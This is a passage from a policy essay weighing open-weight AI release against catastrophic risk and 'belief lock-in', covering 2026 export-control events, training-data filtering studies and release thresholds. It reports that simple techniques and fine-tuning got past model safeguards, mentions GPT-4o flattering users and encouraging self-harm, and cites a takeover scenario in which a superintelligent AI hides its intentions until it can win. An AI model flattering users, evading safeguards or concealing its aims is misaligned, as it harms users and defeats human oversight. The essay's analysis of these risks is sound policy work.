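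Company control can also protect people from a government. PPC Land reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that kept the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and in March a judge blocked the Pentagon's move. The safeguards covered uses of the model, not its opinions, but a provider might need the same legal protection if a government asked it to change a viewpoint rule.

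### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three months later, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off its newest models within hours. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government used export controls to forbid access by any foreign national, including people inside the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the same events for *Fortune*.

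The directive didn't explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

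If Anthropic is right, the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers, because the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards added very little risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It reports that government testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but that finding doesn't confirm Anthropic's comparison with other models.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also rejected more harmless programming requests. According to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reported by DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to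 reimpose the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The argument for restriction depends on being able to withdraw a dangerous model. This episode shows that a closed provider can withdraw a model almost at once, even one like Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model such as Kimi like this.

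Pluralists will notice how little the government needed to use this power. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. By Anthropic's account, officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. The government acted because of a hazard, and nothing suggests that the model's opinions played a part. But a government could use the same power to threaten to withdraw a model whose answers it disliked, and a company that wanted to avoid another suspension might change those answers without being ordered to.

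Having several providers helped users during the suspension, because OpenAI's models and Anthropic's older ones stayed available. If there had been only one provider with one model, the same directive would have left users without any model. However, one government can give orders to every company in its territory, so five American providers may be independent of each other and still all be subject to the Commerce Department. Foreign providers and downloaded copies protect users against such orders better than another American company would.

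Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has also begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
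- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily people can find it

The criterion about existing tools measures marginal risk, so a common scale might have prevented a suspension over abilities that other models already offered. The scale would be a hazard rule shared across the industry, and none of its criteria concerns opinions. Providers could still draw the line between safe and unsafe requests in different places, which matters to defenders such as Hugging Face, because several closed models had refused to help with its legitimate work.

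Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. This resembles Mill's register of poison buyers. The records may expose an attacker, but they also include the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

### The industry letter of July 2026

By July, parts of the US government wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models. The options Axios reported on 20 July, as summarised by PPC Land, included putting Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about innovation had stopped every attempt so far. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

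Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported 25 signatories that day, PPC Land reported 77 on 27 July, and Willison reported 235 on 2 August.

The signatories argue mainly on economic grounds. A start-up, hospital or university can build on an open model without paying for the most advanced system every time, and competition among developers keeps prices down. Customers can also keep control of their data and adapt a model to their own work. The signatories warn of becoming "locked into a single provider", meaning that a customer may be unable to change supplier without losing what it has built.

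They accept that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace. But besides their arguments about defenders' needs and single points of failure, they say that outside researchers can find flaws a closed provider would miss. They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, to pay for shared data and testing tools, and to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions.

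Several signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Shepard (2026) points out that it could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia, whose chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, led the public campaign for the letter. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon can rent out the computers that customers use to run open models. The Next Web observed that the most prominent companies that did not sign, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sold closed models and stood to gain most from a crackdown on open models.

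But OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The letter doesn't commit anybody to publish a model, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that these companies would accept the risks of releasing their own most capable systems.

Fortune (2026) noted that Xi had made a similar case for openness in his speech a week before the letter. The signatories argued that restrictions would drive innovation overseas, while some officials feared that Chinese open models were already gaining too much influence.

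### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic refused to sign. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good.

He gave two reasons why banning American companies from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do with an unpublished model. He also worries that people will misuse AI for biological attacks and cyberattacks, but legitimate American businesses are unlikely to do this. He instead proposed stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation,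 and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but disputed their claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main reason was biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. His argument matches the evidence from misuse tests and incidents.

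Anthropic has a commercial interest of its own, since it sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones. Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his aim. His alternatives could also protect Anthropic. Limits on distillation would stop rivals from copying its models cheaply, and chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic too, though a large company can more easily afford it. The proposal reduces that advantage by exempting less capable models.

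Each of his measures would also affect belief lock-in in ways that neither side mentions:

**Distillation.** In the feedback-loop model, a little learning between rivals was enough to restore lock-in among providers with separate users, so less distillation could make AI systems more independent of one another. It might also slow the followers that narrow a leader's margin in the race model. But distillation is a cheap way for new providers to start, so limiting it would probably leave fewer of them. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal research technique but accept targeted legal action against unlawful copying, so the two sides are closer on this issue than they sound.

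Chip controls would weaken Chinese developers whether or not they publish weights. They could also reduce the variety of views on international politics, where Chinese and American models differ most. That loss might be justified if the controls prevented authoritarian military dominance, but any comparison of the controls' benefits and harms should include it.

**Safety tests.** Tests for biological, cyber and alignment risks target hazards without restricting viewpoints. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes it easy to imagine the government that runs the tests delaying a model for other reasons. Amodei adds that testing must be global to be effective, because a model that fails the tests in one country can do harm from another.

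### Export controls, bans and licences

In the autumn, legal writers asked which restrictions could work and which would be constitutional. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risk only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Meyers (2026), writing with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, asks in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect countries' control over their own technology.

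If a government banned a model already in circulation, it could order large American companies and hosting services to stop using or distributing it, and most would obey. But it could not find every private copy, and foreign websites could keep offering the files. The ban would therefore harm information pluralism, because ordinary users would lose easy access to an alternative, but it would do little to prevent misuse, because a determined attacker could still get the model. Stopping a dangerous model before publication could prevent far more misuse, as long as no comparable model was already available.

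In the United States, that kind of rule raises a question under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Lawfare recounts the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. The State Department used export restrictions to stop him from sharing the program and a paper about it. A court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. But people can read source code, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

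Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law against distributing dangerous weights could survive a First Amendment challenge. Such a law would restrict weights because of what they enable people to do, and courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even for source code. This reasoning closely matches the distinction between hazard rules and viewpoint rules, and it would not support a law against models that express unpopular opinions.

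Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, the requirement to get permission before publishing. To satisfy them, a licensing law would probably need to set clear criteria, require quick decisions, allow appeals to a court and make the government justify each refusal.

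These protections would serve pluralists even if weights turn out not to be speech. An official who must name a dangerous capability, and defend the finding before a judge, can't easily block a model for its politics. But the protections could also increase risk, because proof of danger may arrive too late. Anthropic could not rule out that one of its 2026 models would help with serious weapons, but it had not shown that the model would. If the government had to prove the danger beforehand, it might have to license such a model. A legislature could instead let officials refuse a licence when a developer had not completed specified tests. Missing evidence would then count against release, but officials would not be free to choose among viewpoints.

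In November 2026 the US government tightened its controls on chips but did not change those on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against evading chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators now need a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule took effect on 19 November. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

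The rule resembles Amodei's proposal to block workarounds for obtaining chips. It makes new Chinese models harder to train but doesn't affect anyone's right to publish, download or modify existing ones.

### Who argues from belief lock-in?

Almost everyone in this dispute has a view about how many companies should control AI, but hardly anyone discusses whether people will keep access to opposing beliefs. Among supporters of openness, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, comes closest to discussing this. It argues that the greater risk comes from government restrictions on open models, which could harm innovation and liberty. It also suggests that a variety of models would make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information.

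Cato's argument about liberty is better than its argument about security. Its only example of open models helping a defender is the attack on Hugging Face, which it wrongly attributes to Claude when the attacking agents were OpenAI's.

| Position | Main reasons | Closest approach to belief lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| "Woke AI" order | Accuracy and ideological bias | AI will affect how Americans get information |
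| Industry letter | Access, competition, customer control and security | A "plural" frontier, in the sense of many developers |
| Cato Institute | Liberty and innovation | Government interference with access to information |
| Anthropic | National security and misuse | Permanent dominance by an authoritarian government |

The industry letter's signatories do not discuss whether models from competing frontier developers would give different answers. If the answers are as similar as the comparisons of outputs suggest, several companies could compete at the frontier and still offer users a narrow range of views.

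Amodei fears permanent authoritarian dominance, a form of lock-in by force. This resembles MacAskill's scenario of AI making a regime permanent, but Amodei uses the risk to argue for restricting who can build the most powerful systems. In his view, an additional developer makes lock-in more likely if it serves a government that wants to suppress every alternative.

Pluralists can accept this and still want many independent providers in free countries. Chip controls might keep a dictatorship from imposing its beliefs on others, but they would not help a free society whose members all consult AI systems that make the same mistakes.

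## Designs meant to serve both aims

Several proposals try to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers while leaving people with independent sources of opinion. To compare them, imagine a model called Linden that forty million people ask about news and politics. Tests suggest that it could also guide a beginner through much of the work of growing a dangerous virus. Its developer wants to publish the weights. Pluralists would welcome that, because nobody could then withdraw or rewrite every copy of a source that so many people rely on. People who favor restricting access would object that it would also be impossible to withdraw the model's ability to help someone grow a virus.

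### Release thresholds

Under a threshold system, the developer tests a model before release, and the results determine how open the release may be. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of this kind, in which a developer must show that a model is safe before publishing it. Under the three zones that Tse and colleagues describe, a developer can publish a green-zone model in full. It should release a yellow-zone model in stages, or only to vetted users or through its own service, and it should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

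Tse and colleagues would set lower limits for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model can't watch how people use it. They would judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-funded attacker could make from it. The limits also depend on society's defences, so a model too dangerous to publish today might become publishable once those defences improve.

Linden would fall in the yellow or red zone. People could then get its political answers, like its virology, only through the provider's service, because the weights come as one file. The developer could reduce this loss by publishing an older or smaller version that passes the tests, since a model can explain a tax bill without knowing virology. But that helps information pluralism only if people use the weaker version, and many may prefer a single system that is best at everything.

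The release of GLM-5.3 shows that it matters a great deal who applies the threshold. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the three-zone framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, gave the model to vetted security partners first, then offered it through its own service, and published the weights last. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly justifying a delayed open release on safety grounds.

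Anthropic's staff then tested the published model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in finding its model dangerous. Still, Z.AI followed a staged process and published a model that a rival considers dangerous. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous to release.

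A government could set one threshold for all developers, and Anthropic has called for mandatory tests. But the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed how easily a government can block a model on weak evidence. Pluralists would therefore want a law to name the dangerous abilities in advance and exclude political content from the tests.

### Removing hazardous material from the training data

Under a threshold, developers withhold the whole model because of one skill. They could instead try to build a model that never acquires the skill. Training a finished model to refuse is a weak substitute, because the knowledge remains and a few hundred steps of further training can usually bring it out.

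O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the alternative by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to possible weapons. Their strict filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program in the last stage of training to keep documents that only looked dangerous.

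The filtered models scored much lower on questions about the removed subjects, and no better than chance on the harder of two question formats. Their unrelated abilities did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge.

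When the researchers supplied a passage containing the missing information, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, prevented this. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such an attacker could read the passage without a model's help, though a beginner might not understand it.

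Ten thousand steps may also cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing power needed to reverse this safeguard would cost under $100. The attacker still needs suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the main obstacle, since the test questions and harmless stand-in documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce. But one skilled group could spare others this work by republishing the restored model.

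Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words instead of whole documents, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous passage. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a test they tried to remove medical knowledge and keep the rest of biology. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are large.

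Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models became worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, while their predictions for other proteins hardly changed. But most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, with almost none in the family that includes influenza, a much more likely cause of a pandemic. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 even for the largest model.

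A model may also learn filtered knowledge from the data that remains. *ViroBench* (2026) found that a model trained on DNA without viral sequences was still highly competitive at classifying viruses, and suggests that it learned from remnants of old viruses in their hosts' genomes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering proved ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that developers seldom publish enough detail for others to compare results.

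Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to reverse. *DETER* (2026) filters out unwanted knowledge and also actively suppresses it during training. It cites evidence that an attacker who chooses better training settings can overcome safeguards much sooner than earlier tests implied, so published durability figures may be too high.

Filtering Linden's training data would preserve more pluralism than a threshold would, because its developer could publish the weights and people could still retrain the model to argue for any political position. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or loyalty to a set of principles. If they are right, a developer could use filtering to enforce a hazard rule but would have difficulty using it to enforce an ideology.

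Filtering training data could still be a good way to hide an event. The facts of a massacre or a rigged election, like the dangerous knowledge that developers filter out for safety, are precise and come from a small share of documents. If a government required developers to remove those documents, the resulting soft censorship would be harder to undo than a model's refusal to answer, because somebody would have to notice the gap and still have the documents to fill it. Developers who filter for safety should therefore publish the list of subjects they remove, even if they keep the removed texts secret.

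### Values that users can set

Suppose the developer keeps Linden closed and fixes only its hazard rules. Users, or communities such as a church, a party or a town, decide how it handles everything else. They could write standing instructions, such as telling it to give the best case for each side of a dispute before its own view. They could also ask the provider to retrain a copy on texts they choose.

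Evidence for this design is limited. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to get more varied answers by rewording requests, and their results suggest that instructions change what a model emphasizes more than the range of answers it gives.

Retraining could add views that the original model lacks, but Tse and colleagues note that customers who retrain a closed model through its provider's service can also override its safeguards. Retraining gives a community the most control over Linden's values, but it also poses the greatest threat to Linden's hazard rules.

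*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique called GRAM that might loosen this link. A model learns sensitive subjects such as virology in separate modules, and removing a module leaves something close to a model that was never trained on the subject. In a test with five combinations of abilities, this took a fifth of the compute needed to train five separately filtered models. Linden's provider could remove the virology module before letting a community retrain its copy, and keep the complete model for hospitals and vaccine laboratories.

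Settings have no effect for people who never change them. If 90 per cent of users keep the default, two users chosen at random will both have it 81 per cent of the time (0.9²). People who do change the settings may choose a system that agrees with them, so one company could create Gooen's closed camps on its own. The provider can also withdraw the settings at any time, by choice or on a government's orders.

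This last weakness is why some people insist on open weights. In his August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that an AI system can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. He thinks open weights could decide whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", though he accepts there are other, harder ways to stay free. In his terms, a user choosing from a single company's options is still closer to a serf, even if those options are well chosen.

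### Shared hazard rules without shared viewpoint rules

In one design, every provider refuses to help grow a dangerous virus, but each writes its own rules for political questions. An attacker refused by one provider gets the same refusal from the others, while a voter who distrusts one provider's account of an election can ask another. The design preserves any differences of opinion among providers but doesn't create them.

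Providers must also decide whether to share only the rule or also the filter that enforces it. Suppose a filter lets 2 per cent of dangerous requests through and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of legitimate ones. If five providers use five independent filters like this, about 10 per cent of dangerous requests will get past at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁵), but only one legitimate request in 100,000 will fail everywhere (0.1⁵). If all five use the same filter, only 2 per cent of dangerous requests will get through, but all five providers will block the same 10 per cent of legitimate requests, which could include a vaccine researcher's.

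Sharing a filter protects the public from attackers but leaves legitimate users more exposed to the filter's mistakes. Hugging Face had a similar problem when several closed models refused to help it investigate an attack. A shared filter is probably justified for a danger as large as a pandemic, if researchers can prove who they are and get refusals lifted quickly. Independent filters seem better for ordinary programming, where defenders need the same help as attackers.

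The design also works only if every capable provider joins, and it can't bind people who run a model themselves. So a shared hazard rule for open models would have to apply before release, as a threshold or a requirement to filter the training data.

### Safeguards outside the model

An attacker who has good instructions still needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works whether the attacker learned the method from Linden, another model or a textbook. It also restricts pluralism less than any of the other designs, because it doesn't affect what anybody reads about politics.

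Screening has gaps, however. A buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen, so the weakest-link problem arises in this industry too. A buyer can also avoid the companies by using equipment that makes DNA in a private laboratory. And a list of known threats can miss a new one, so screening would protect less against a model that could design an unfamiliar pathogen than against one that could only help a beginner copy a known one. But where screening works, a model can be more capable before publishing it becomes too dangerous, so rules for DNA suppliers could allow more open models.

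Delayed release gives defenders a head start on attackers. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. That figure is for vulnerabilities found, not repaired, so it doesn't show how much safer the software had become. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and that anyone could download it.

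Vaccines take much longer than software repairs, so a delay would do less to contain Linden's biological risk unless governments used the time to improve DNA screening or outbreak detection. The delay would usually affect pluralism little, since a model a few months old can still explain most political disputes. During an election, however, the people chosen for early access would have a better source of information than everyone else. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a trusted defender.

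### Where hazard rules block legitimate knowledge

All five designs assume that someone can separate dangerous knowledge from the rest. The line is blurred in biology, where vaccine developers ask many of the same questions as weapon-makers. Alexander complains that Claude Fable "seizes up" at biology questions, though he says it has since become slightly more graceful. Filtering has the same problem earlier in the process. Casper and colleagues note that the filter in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments removed many harmless documents, and they consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in hacking.

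*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes a more selective safeguard. The developer trains the model on hazardous questions paired with refusals, and also on the same questions with their real answers, which follow a special marker. In normal use the marker is absent, so the model refuses those questions but can still answer similar harmless ones. This suits a closed model better than an open one, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who downloaded them could presumably supply the marker or train the refusals away.

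When the line between hazardous and general biology is unclear, filtering training data can also affect a model's answers to political questions. Suppose a user asks Linden whether the virus that caused COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The question is politically contested, and answering it well takes some knowledge of how scientists alter viruses. A model without virology might repeat the most common view in the news stories it was trained on, and the user would have no sign that technical evidence was missing. A rule written only to remove hazards can therefore narrow opinion on a few questions. Filters that keep general explanations and remove only laboratory instructions would reduce this effect.

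### Does disinformation bring the two aims into direct conflict?

One way to tell hazards from viewpoints is to ask whether the harm depends on what people believe. Instructions for growing a virus are dangerous whatever the public thinks, but a false claim that a vaccine kills people is harmful only if people believe it. To prevent that harm by controlling content, a provider has to decide what is true and control which claims people see.

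If Linden's provider forbids the claim that officials rigged an election, the ban protects users if the claim is false but protects the officials if it is true. The provider may not know whether the claim is true, especially in the first days, when the answer matters most. Forbidding only deliberate falsehoods doesn't solve this problem, because a propagandist, a novelist and a historian of propaganda can all send the same request.

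In content policy, the two aims conflict most directly over disinformation. A well-written rule on weapons reduces catastrophic risk and has little effect on belief lock-in. A rule against disinformation can reduce risk but make lock-in worse, since removing every claim officials consider false would also leave official errors uncorrected.

But the restrictive side has less reason to insist on such a rule, since disinformation alone is unlikely to cause mass deaths. Many disinformation campaigns depend on methods that a rule can forbid without judging the message, such as running thousands of fake accounts or impersonating a newspaper. Social media companies can enforce such rules even when the text came from a downloaded model, much as a DNA supplier can screen an order without knowing where the buyer learned the method.

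Labels on AI-generated text would be harder to enforce because, as Tse and colleagues point out, people who run an open-weight model can remove any label built into it. This is a drawback of open weights, but it is a reason to watch how accounts behave rather than to restrict what models may say.

Persuasion thresholds could threaten pluralism more than content rules do. The framework that Tse and colleagues adopt includes large-scale persuasion among its red lines, alongside biological and cyber threats. If regulators set the threshold near the level of persuasiveness that Hackenburg and colleagues reached with a model small enough to run on a laptop, they could bar almost every useful open model, including those with no dangerous knowledge. A persuasion threshold should therefore require evidence of mass harm, rather than a high score in a persuasion experiment.

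The most serious conflict is over whether to publish the weights of models like Linden, which are valuable as an independent source and dangerous as a laboratory guide. Filtering or modules may eventually separate the benefit from the danger. Until they do so reliably, the provider can only release both to everyone or limit both to users of its own service.

### Weights that nobody can recall and beliefs that nobody revises

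Each side says that the mistake it warns against is the one that can't be undone. This is more certain for the release of model weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

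Pluralists value this permanence because a company or government could change a model's politics for everyone with the same power OpenAI used to correct GPT-4o.

But permanence benefits some uses more than others. A five-year-old copy of Linden contains no information about last week's election, so it quickly loses value for news unless somebody keeps retraining it. Its account of older history and moral arguments stays useful longer, and information on how to grow an existing virus hardly ages at all. Permanent release is therefore a bad choice for news and biology together, because the danger outlasts the usefulness.

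Uncertainty is another reason to delay publishing a model, because a developer can't take it back afterwards. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that publishing Linden would do 100 units of harm, and that a year of further testing would settle the question but lose 3 units of benefit. The expected harm from publishing now is 10 units, so waiting is better. That would no longer be true if the tests couldn't settle the question, or if they took ten years.

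A long delay before release could itself have effects that are hard to reverse. If everyone has learned to trust the same closed system by the time the tests end, few people may want an alternative. One delayed release is unlikely to have that effect, but a permanent ban on all strong open models might.

Locked-in beliefs have so far been less permanent than published weights, as the fall of geocentrism shows. Nobody has shown that chatbots have locked in a belief, let alone irreversibly. But if advanced AI did let a government enforce its values forever, the loss would be greater than in most disasters, because survivors of a pandemic can still learn from it and change their laws. Publishing weights is irreversible but may be harmless, whereas a loss of pluralism may be reversible but could affect every later generation. This favours equal caution about publishing specific dangerous abilities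 and about giving anyone lasting control over what all models say.

### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander is neutral about open weights and thinks they probably can't last, but he would rather wait for the first harms than campaign for a ban now. He says people resent even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then demand drastic action once it strikes, as they did after the 11 September 2001 attacks and COVID-19. Because campaigning early uses up political goodwill, he thinks it is worth doing only when waiting for the first visible harm would mean acting too late.

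He thinks that a takeover by superintelligent AI meets this condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. Hacking doesn't meet it. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

Biological attacks worry him more, but he takes comfort that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He also expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He imagines anthrax letters killing two people instead of one, and the government panicking and banning everything. Supporters of open weights would by then have had a chance to prove him wrong, which he thinks they deserve because the potential benefits are large.

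Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the short period between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement, in which case the first warning would be the catastrophe itself. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would be enough to alarm the public.

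How reassuring this is depends on the rate of attempts and the length of the warning period, and nobody knows either. If attempts occur at random, at an average of r per year, the chance of seeing none during a warning period of T years is e^(−rT).

| Attempts per year | Half a year of warning | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 2% |

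With one attempt every two years and a one-year warning period, there is a 61 per cent chance of no warning. If AI makes attempts four times as frequent, as Alexander's reply would suggest, the chance falls to 14 per cent. These figures favour his argument, because they count every attempt as a warning, even one that fails unnoticed or leaves no sign that the attacker used AI.

His appeal to hacking also has a weakness, because alarm about it may lead governments to restrict models that are good at hacking, which need not be the ones that are good at biology. A more serious gap in the argument is that a ban can't recall models people have already downloaded. Suppose an attacker uses a model published in January, the attack comes in October, and investigators take until the following March to establish that AI helped. By then, developers have spent fourteen months publishing newer and probably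 stronger models. The ban would have to come before the dangerous model is released, so the useful warning period is shorter than it looks. Özcan and colleagues warn for similar reasons that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

### When would open release become too dangerous?

Some people whose main fear is losing control of AI would tolerate open release even if they expected it to cause many deaths. Suppose that publishing a model like Linden raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by 0.3 percentage points. That would cause 90,000 deaths a year in expectation. But publication would also let independent researchers study and modify a strong model and show the public what AI can do. If this reduced the yearly chance of an AI takeover that kills everyone by only one in 10,000, it would save about 800,000 lives a year in expectation.

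On this view, release becomes too dangerous when models can do any of the following:

- speed up AI research significantly, for example by half
- copy themselves and keep running without human help
- speed up research into new biological weapons, as opposed to helping amateurs make known ones

At that stage, open weights would increase the larger risks they were supposed to reduce. People who hold this view think opponents of AI takeover should use their influence elsewhere rather than campaign for dangerous releases, and that developers who do publish weights should at least filter out dangerous virology and press for better DNA screening.

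The calculation depends on the figure of one in 10,000, which nobody can measure. If the true figure were one in 100,000, publication would save about 80,000 lives but cause 90,000 deaths. Developers could also achieve much of the benefit by giving outside researchers full access to a model without publishing it. The case for publication is therefore stronger where companies refuse such access.

### Would belief lock-in give a warning?

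Alexander's case depends on people noticing the harms. A hacked hospital or a death from anthrax makes the news, but a society that is settling on a false belief may think it is finally reaching agreement. Its members would need an independent source to discover the error, and lock-in involves the loss of such sources. A government that waits for identifiable victims before acting against lock-in might therefore never act.

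People would notice some kinds of lock-in, at least at first, such as a government ordering every provider to teach one doctrine or withdrawing models that criticised it. Gradual lock-in, in which users and similar models confirm each other's views, would be harder to notice because it has no obvious first incident. Researchers could look for early signs, such as a growing share of people who use only one system or a decline in the number of positions that models mention on disputed questions. But the studies of chat logs show how hard such signs are to interpret, and a government might not act on statistical trends alone.

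By Alexander's own test, gradual lock-in, like AI takeover, is a danger that justifies acting before the first harm. It is less urgent because it would probably take years and people could reverse much of it along the way, so the precautions can be more modest. None of the following would require anyone to publish Linden's virology. Governments could keep the right to publish models that pass hazard tests, libraries could store old models and the texts on political subjects that developers filter out, and providers could disclose their viewpoint rules.
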